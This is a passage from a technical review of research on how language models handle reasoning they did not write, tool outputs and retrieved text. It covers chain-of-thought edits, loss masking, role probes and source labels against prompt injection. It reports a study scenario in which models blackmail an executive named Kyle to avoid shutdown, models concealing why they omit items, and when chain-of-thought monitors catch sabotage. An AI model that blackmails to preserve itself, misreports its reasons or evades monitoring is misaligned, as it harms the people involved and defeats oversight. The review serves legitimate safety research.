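| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 78.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 3.8 | 70.5 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 4.5 | 77.8 |
| Resampled in place | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 87.4 |

Macar and colleagues say that models often ignored or quickly overrode the off-policy sentences. But in the blackmail scenario, the model changed its immediate plan almost as often after these sentences as after resampled ones. The much larger difference in final actions must therefore come mostly from what the model wrote later or from the kind of change it made. A new plan isn't necessarily better. For example, after the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered using the affair against him. The table also doesn't show how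 often plans change in unedited reasoning, where changes may be common too.

Comparing the last two rows is the most informative way to assess the effect of authorship. The tested model wrote the sentences in both rows, but they had a large effect on its actions only when it had sampled them in the context where they appeared. Sentences it had written elsewhere had about as little effect as sentences by people or other models. This suggests that how well a sentence fits its context matters more than who wrote it.

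### Is it the fit or the wording?

The resampled and inserted sentences differed in wording as well as source. This is unavoidable, because the same sentence after the same text would give the same predictions whoever supplied it. At any given point, the advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from their words and how they relate to the text before them.

In the published examples, one sentence taken from another context, "But I'm not sure," could follow almost anything, and the model continued with its plan. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" came just after the model had speculated that Kyle's mistress might have the passcode, so it cast doubt on a specific idea. The model then switched to writing to the board. Resampled sentences may work better because they are more specific, whether or not they are more probable.

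Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to their log-probabilities under the model. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones, which suggests that high probability isn't enough. They conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than token probability. But the agent's sentences may also have been less specific to the argument, and this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

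Selection could also contribute. Sampling produces a sentence of doubt only where the model has some chance of expressing doubt. If the researchers found suitable candidates more often where the decision was still open, the positions of the resampled sentences would have given them an advantage.

A crossed design would help separate the effect of a sentence's wording from the effect of its fit with the context. Researchers could take one sentence of doubt that the model sampled in each of two chains of thought, then insert each sentence into both chains. Each sentence would be on-policy in one chain and off-policy in the other, so differences in wording would cancel out on average. If the sentences still worked better in their original chains, fit with the context would be the explanation.

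The pattern also changed when Macar and colleagues tested competition mathematics problems. Resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, more than any other kind of sentence, compared with only 9.2% for handwritten ones. The model also changed its plan more often after handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. A general question, such as whether a step is right, makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation.

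### A handwritten thought that changes the answer

Off-policy reasoning can also have a very large effect. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an item that models almost always included, such as Einstein. They then inserted a thought that the model should leave that item out, for either a plausible reason or an absurd one, such as hatred of humans.

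The table gives the percentage of answers that still included the item.

| Model | No inserted thought | Plausible reason | Absurd reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

The absurd reason worked better than the plausible one on two of the models and about equally well on the third. It should have worked worse if improbable text had little influence simply because it was improbable. But the absurd version was also more emphatic, with phrases such as "NO Einstein", so this comparison doesn't isolate probability either.

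The inserted thoughts in this experiment gave a specific, easy instruction, and the task of listing great scientists has no single correct answer. A sentence such as "But I'm not sure" gives no instruction, and the model can express uncertainty and still carry out its plan. The presence or absence of an instruction in the inserted text probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

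Hao and colleagues also moved one hint between roles in a case study about omitting Lincoln. When the hint was in the user's message, the model described it as the user's wish. When it was in the system prompt, the model attributed it to the assistant's thinking section. The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln", as if it had decided this itself, only when the hint was in its reasoning. The position of the text evidently affects how a model describes its origin, but the researchers wrote the hint in all three cases.

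When the team asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the absurd inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases and the plausible one in 14% to 71%, depending on the model. In the remaining cases they gave different explanations, such as wanting a diverse list. Some chat software removes old reasoning before a follow-up question, which would make an honest explanation impossible, but at least one printed answer accurately describes the inserted thought. Anyone reading the chain of thought would have found the reason, so this experiment is stronger evidence against relying on models' later explanations than against reading their reasoning.

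### Ideas that return after deletion

Deleting a sentence can also have no effect because the model repeats the idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample the reasoning from the deleted sentence onward and find the later sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the two are similar enough, they resample again from that later sentence. The resilience score is the number of times the idea reappears before a resample no longer contains it.

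They then measure how much the idea matters when it is absent from the rest of the reasoning. Let $A$ be the final action, sorted into six categories from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence $S$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid \text{nothing like } S \text{ appears}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S \text{ is kept})\big)$$

where the first distribution uses only continuations in which no sentence similar to $S$ appears.

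Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," had the lowest resilience in all four models tested, typically disappearing after one to four rounds. Their importance was also negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. With only two possible actions, an idea would have an importance of about 0.002 nats if removing it lowered the rate of blackmail from 60% to 57%. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had little effect, even when the model had sampled them in place.

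Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about the affair, mattered more. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself. A chain of thought that never contains anything like a plan to threaten Kyle will seldom end in a threat, regardless of why the plan is absent. Selecting only continuations that leave out a sentence's content can therefore make that sentence look more influential than it was.

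The low score for self-preservation isn't affected by this problem in the same way, but it concerns only written statements. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal representations may differ from its text. A model could be disposed to avoid shutdown without writing that it wants to survive, and deleting such a sentence where it does appear would not remove the disposition.

### Reasoning written under a hint

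Researchers can move a whole stretch of reasoning to a different prompt instead of editing a sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

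They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first sentence of the reasoning and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. As they kept more of the reasoning, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. Since the hint was no longer in the context, it must have influenced the answer through the text it had helped produce.

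Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They propose that the hint repeatedly affects small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. Their account differs from the idea that a model picks an answer first and then invents an argument for it, although they accept that some of that may also happen.

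The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this account than it seems, because the researchers selected chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of runs without any hint. If we collect those runs and resample from later and later points, the share of resampled runs that give that answer must rise, on average, from 20% to nearly 100%. A good control would resample reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the curves matched, the gradual rise would be a general feature of how this model's reasoning reaches an answer.

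The experiment shows that off-policy text can guide a model when there is enough of it. Both the moved reasoning and the single sentences that had little effect on blackmail came from the same model in another context. But the moved reasoning was a continuous argument about the same question, starting at the beginning, and the model had no competing argument of its own to return to.

In a related test that did not involve moving text, Qwen3-8B screened resumes that were identical except for names suggesting the candidate's gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention these factors in their reasoning. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared statistically accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black female and White male names, although the result was significant for only five of the eight resumes. An unmentioned influence can therefore leave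 a pattern across many chains of thought even when no single one reveals it.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

A model that depends on having written its own reasoning should do worse when it continues another model's. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 60.8% on mathematics problems when it worked alone, but accuracy fell to 36.2% when Gemma-3-1B took over after the first quarter of Llama's reasoning. The paper attributes losses like this to differences between model families, but in this case the second model is also about a seventieth the size of the first.

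von Recum and colleagues varied both the model that began the reasoning and the model that finished it. They edited the reasoning 30% of the way through and then let the same model or another one continue. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least five of eight attempts.

| Reasoning finished by | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
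|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The result changed by more than 30 points when a different model finished the reasoning, but by at most 3.2 points when a different model began it. The smallest model did slightly better with either of the other models' reasoning than with its own. All the models could solve these problems, and two of the three had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so their styles may have been similar. Even so, the results give no sign that a model benefits much from having written the opening itself.

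A successful handover also doesn't show that the second model followed the first one's argument. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short and gave them to other models, which either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning. They found that a receiving model may extract an answer already in the text, build its own reasoning on the text, or rely on what it already knows. The dominant behavior varied between benchmarks.

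The same two conditions could help explain why an answer stays the same after a mistake is planted in the reasoning. If the model answers wrongly when it must reply immediately but correctly when it can continue reasoning, it probably used the mistaken step and then corrected it. If the mistake doesn't change even the immediate answer, the model may not be using that step. The test is imperfect because stopping the reasoning early is itself unusual for the model.

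### Reading reasoning to anticipate actions

An edit that changes the answer shows that the written reasoning can influence the answer, but not that it explains the answer completely. In the experiment with the professor's hint, the written reasoning strongly affected the answer but didn't mention the hint that had shaped it.

Editing the text also doesn't reveal the model's internal computation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's point that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026), a pilot study, changed internal activations instead of words, replacing those at the reasoning tokens with activations from runs without reasoning. The answers often depended only weakly on the reasoning, especially on general questions, though certain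 stretches of it mattered in some arithmetic and logic problems. This method avoids inserting odd sentences, but it can put the network into an unusual internal state, so a small effect can again be interpreted in more than one way.

A sentence can help a monitor predict an action without causing it. In the resume study, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. Similarly, statements about survival might help predict blackmail even if deleting them wouldn't prevent it. To measure how well they predict it, researchers would have to compare how often such statements appear in runs that end in blackmail and in runs that don't.

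The blackmail results suggest that inserting a generic question about ethics into a model's reasoning would do little to stop a harmful plan. Resampling until the model raises the concern itself worked better, but the researchers describe it as too resource-intensive for live monitoring at present. A developer would also have to check the final action, since an idea removed at one point can return later.

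Monitoring is likely to work best on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families with hints of varying difficulty. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but when using the hint required computation, they followed it at close to the baseline rate. A complicated act of sabotage would probably require more written planning than a one-word answer, which would give a monitor more to read. But a more capable model may need less written planning. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of eight tasks.

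## Tool outputs and retrieved text

Suppose a user asks an agent when the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland opened. The right answer is 1964, but the context contains the wrong year, 1946. The error might be in a web page that the agent's search tool returned, in the user's message, or in an answer the agent gave a few turns earlier. The digits are the same in each case, but the surrounding markers and text differ, so the model may respond differently.

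Ideally, a model would treat text from others differently from text it generated. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that a web page or a user's statement is evidence about the bridge, but the model's own guess is not. To follow that rule, the model has to keep track of where each piece of text came from.

### How software marks a tool's output

Conventions for marking tool text vary. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each call from the model carries an identifier, which the developer's software uses to match the result to the call. Anthropic's code examples put the result in a special block inside a message with the role "user", so a web page and a user's statement share a role but differ in block type. In the format for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the tool's name replaces the role and the assistant appears as the recipient, according to vllm-mlx's *harmony render*.

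In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine and inserted the retrieved passages into the model's own reply, between a pair of tags. The retrieved text and the model's reasoning are therefore in the same turn, separated only by the tags. If the model makes an invalid call, the software also inserts first-person text that the model didn't generate: "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

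### Using text without learning to write it

A search agent's attempts at a task contain retrieved pages as well as its own words. Suppose the agent reads a page that gives the wrong year, finds the right year on another page and answers correctly. If reinforcement learning rewarded every token in the attempt, the model would become more likely to generate the text of the first page, including the wrong year.

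Developers prevent this with a loss mask, which assigns each token a value $I_t$ of 1 if the model sampled it and 0 if it came from outside. Leaving out the limits that Jin and colleagues place on each update, training increases

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,A_t\,\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the attempt, and $A_t$ estimates how much better the attempt turned out than expected. Retrieved tokens add nothing to the sum themselves, but they remain in $y_{<t}$ and so affect the prediction of every later token. The model learns to use the page without learning to write it.

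*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual rule for agents, which is to train on the reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and mask tool results and retrieved passages. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) points out that without the mask, the model learns to generate outside content instead of learning when and how to search. Jin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions. It gave exactly the right answer 43.1% of the time after training with the mask and 34.3% after training without it.

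Information can still move from masked text into trained text. If the agent writes "the first page gives 1946" in its reasoning, it has sampled those tokens, so training includes them. *R-Search* (2025) uses this deliberately, masking the retrieved documents but training on the evidence the model writes down from them, so that the model gets better at selecting and restating what it has read.

Some newer methods also train on tool text, but with a different objective. *ECHO* (2026) adds a second loss for predicting terminal output, because even a failed attempt produces error messages and file listings that show how the environment responds. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result. Their unmasked version rewarded or penalized retrieved text according to the outcome of the whole attempt, whereas the extra loss in *ECHO* trains the model to predict the output accurately whether or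 not the attempt succeeded.

However, much tool output is unpredictable. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) gives the examples of IDs, product names and random strings, and replaces the usual loss of $-\ln p$ for each token with $1-p$. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the gradient on the token's logit has a magnitude of 0.999 under the usual loss and about 0.001 under the replacement. Training therefore does little to make the model memorize random strings. *Model What Matters* (2026) instead uses the agent's later responses to select which parts of the output to learn from.

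*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that writes the environment's responses, such as the error message when an agent's script runs out of memory. Unlike an agent, this model generates the tool output and receives the agent's actions as supplied text. Which text counts as "outside" text therefore depends on what a model's developers trained it to write.

### When a generated passage contradicts a retrieved one

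Tan and colleagues (*Blinded by Generated Contexts*, 2024) tested what models do when a passage from a search contradicts one that a model wrote. For each question, they had a model write a short background passage and retrieved a Wikipedia passage of similar length. They kept the questions where the two passages, given separately, led to different answers and only one answer was right. Then they gave the model both passages in random order.

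GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered correctly 71% to 95% of the time when only the generated passage was right, but 15% to 22% of the time when only the retrieved passage was right. For example, if a model's own passage gave 1946 and Wikipedia gave 1964, the model would usually answer 1946.

The models also favored passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly, so the bias toward generated passages was not simply a preference for their own words. Tan and colleagues found two better explanations. Generated passages resembled the question more closely, and the bias was stronger where this difference was larger. Retrieved passages were also often incomplete, because search software cuts articles into fixed-length pieces. When the team cut generated passages off in the same way, GPT-3.5's bias on one set of questions fell from 0.75 to 0.48, on a scale where 0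 means no preference and 1 means always following the generated passage. Agreement with the model's memory mattered little, since the bias was about as strong on questions where the model's answer without any passage differed from both passages.

The experiment supplied both passages to the model, so it compares two kinds of writing, not two roles. Its result is consistent with the more recent finding, described earlier, that models generally prefer model-written text but show no detectable extra preference for their own.

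*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, on 200 factual questions. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they did so in 95% to 99% of cases, so they can set aside their own knowledge when instructed to.

In another condition, closer to the bridge example, the software placed the model's earlier answer in the assistant's turn, and the user then reported a source that contradicted it. Jeripity Venkata compared the responses with those to a single message containing the same wrong claim and an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. For obscure subjects, the model reached opposite conclusions in 71 pairs of responses, about a fifth of the total. Yet the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar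 (0.784 on a scale where 1 is identical) as in pairs with the same conclusion (0.817). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in both responses, but accepted in only one of them that he might be a politician.

The reasoning in such a case shows what the model knows about the subject but not why it favored one source. But the similarity score mostly reflects the topic, so it could miss a single decisive sentence. The two prompts also contained different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an earlier answer in the assistant's turn.

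### From the page or from memory?

A right answer is harder to trace than a wrong one. If the agent finds a page that gives 1964 and answers "1964", it may have used the page or remembered the year. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test for this by replacing the year in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asking again. The model used the passages if its answer changes to the false year, and its memory if the answer stays at 1964.

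Among the classifiable answers, the share that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. For the largest Qwen model, the share rose from 8.5% when the false year was two to five years off to 17.6% when it was more than a century off. A model may answer from memory because the edited passage looks wrong, even if it relied on the passage before the edit. The test therefore can't fully establish how the model produced its original answer.

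In 25.7% of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the false value, gave the value it remembered and objected to the source. The other five models did this six times in total. A model can evidently notice altered text because it knows the right answer, without any information about who altered it.

Citations don't show which answers came from memory. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as they did for answers from the passages. The citations for answers from memory were always wrong in the test, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage.

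The standard check, which uses a separate model to judge whether a passage supports the claim, was indistinguishable from chance for all six models. The most successful methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the passages, and had an average AUROC of about 0.79. If a model gives "1964" a probability of 0.02 without the page and 0.95 with it, the page probably supplied the year. If the probability is already 0.9 without the page, the model could have answered without it but may still have used it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their detector measures whether a model could answer without the passages rather than whether it used them.

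A detector of this quality would also raise many false alarms. For instance, it might catch 68% of the answers from memory while also flagging 25% of the rest. If 8% of answers came from memory, only about one in five flagged answers would be from memory.

### Role inferred from style

A model can lose track of a text's source even when markers identify it. The markers are themselves tokens, and the network has to carry their meaning forward to the words that follow. When the model processes "1946" in the middle of a long web page, the tool marker may be thousands of tokens back, and the style of the nearby text may suggest a different role.

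*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured this with role probes, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's activations. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary web text, putting each passage under five markers in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same under every marker, so the probes could learn only from how the markers changed the activations.

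The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation under a user marker. Tool markers also had little effect. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, real user messages placed under a tool marker still had a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool text.

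A model might internally represent a search result that quotes a forum post, such as "I'm sure it was 1946, can you check?", more like a user's message than a tool result. Ye and colleagues found that models represent text less like a system instruction the later it appears, with or without a system marker.

They conclude that the model's internal representations don't preserve role boundaries. That may be too strong, because the probes could distinguish the markers on neutral web text, so the markers do affect the representations. Style may have a larger effect along the directions the probes measure, and other directions could still carry information about the marker. Researchers could check by training a new probe on user messages under both user and tool markers. If it identified the marker reliably, the representations would still contain that information, even if the model gave more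 weight to style.

Models' behavior also shows that markers matter when style doesn't conflict with them. Pan and colleagues constructed conversations in which the user and the assistant made equally plain statements about colors, and some models still strongly favored the user's statements.

The weakness is serious because outside text sometimes contains instructions the user never gave (prompt injection). Role probes might help detect these instructions. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.631 to 0.822 for an adapted probe on a Qwen and a Gemma model, in a test it describes as exploratory. A probe with these scores would need to be combined with other defenses.

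### A source label on every token

If a model can't reliably infer the source of a text, developers can make the source a separate input. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) modifies existing models to do this and calls the result a Provenance-Aware Transformer. The software gives every token one of four labels: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the assistant's earlier output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted outside text.

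The label enters the network in two places. First, each label has a learned vector, which the network adds to the token's usual vector:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{E}_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha\,\mathbf{E}_{\text{org}}[r_i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $r_i$ is its label, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that sets the strength of the label. Second, the labels affect attention. When the network processes position $i$, it scores each earlier position $j$ to determine how much to draw on it, and the new design adds a term for the pair of labels:

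$$\text{score}(i,j) = c_{ij} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the standard score, which depends only on the contents of the two positions. At the start of the last training stage, $B$ is a large negative number when assistant or user tokens attend to untrusted ones, and zero for every other pair. If a web page would normally receive 60% of the attention at some position, setting $B$ to −5 (a value chosen for illustration) would reduce its share to about 1%.

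The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of tests in which the model followed an instruction hidden in outside text. The last column gives the length-adjusted percentage of ordinary requests for which a judge preferred the model's answer to the original model's, so 50 means equal quality.

| Version | Tests similar to training | Three new test sets | Preferred on ordinary requests |
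|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5 | 17.2–24.1 | 50 |
| Same kind of training, no labels | 0.8 | 0.3–8.6 | 58.1 |
| With source labels | 0.7 | 0–0.03 | 48.8 |

Training alone produced most of the improvement on familiar tests, while the labels made a clearer difference on new ones. The pattern was similar for Qwen and Mistral models of about the same size. Switching off the attention term raised the failure rate on the familiar tests to 72%, far above the original model's rate. This result may exaggerate the term's importance, because the model never trained without it.

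The design has drawbacks. Llama's answers to ordinary requests were preferred less often than those of the version trained without labels, and Mistral's answers were preferred to the original model's only 42.7% of the time. The method also requires access to the weights and two rounds of training. The first round used 105,000 examples, and skipping it cut Llama's preference rate to 28.7%.

The attention term has a larger drawback that the table doesn't show. It suppresses all untrusted text, whether that text contains an instruction or a fact. If the software labels a whole search result as untrusted, the model may be protected from unwanted text on one page but unable to use a fact on another. The training examples avoid this problem because they label only the inserted instruction as untrusted and the surrounding document as trusted. Real software wouldn't know in advance which sentence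 to label. The tests on ordinary requests didn't cover the use of retrieved text either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest finer labels, such as separate ones for trusted and untrusted documents.

Source labels let the network treat two contexts with the same words differently, because contexts with different labels are different inputs. In this respect, the design resembles Ortega and colleagues' proposal to use separate symbols for a model's own tokens and everyone else's. But the model didn't necessarily sample every token with label 1. The answers in the training data came from existing datasets and from Claude, so the model learned the label from text that others had written. A prefill would also receive label 1 if the software treated it as earlier assistant output. The team didn't test whether the label changes how a model reasons about its own claims.

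### Contexts that alternate between sources

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested self-recognition in simple prompts and conversations. They note that an agent's context mixes its own words with large amounts of tool output, retrieved documents and file contents, and they don't know how the self-recognition they found works when the source of the text changes so often.

Their results suggest that the many surprising tokens in a file listing full of random names could leave the model less certain even after it resumes writing. They also suggest that the assistant marker might instead restore the model's usual certainty within a few words. Researchers could test this by taking an agent's record, keeping every tool result and replacing only the agent's own text with another model's. If the model were still more certain after its own text than after the replacement, it would still be recognizing its own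 text despite the interruptions.

None of the experiments above put the same wrong figure in a search result, a user's message and the model's own earlier turn. Researchers could do this with the bridge example by putting "The bridge opened in 1946" in each place, following it with the same neutral request, and counting how often the model repeats the error. They would need to repeat the test with the sentence rewritten in the style of a web page, a user and an assistant. Otherwise, a difference between roles might only reflect how well the wording suits each one.
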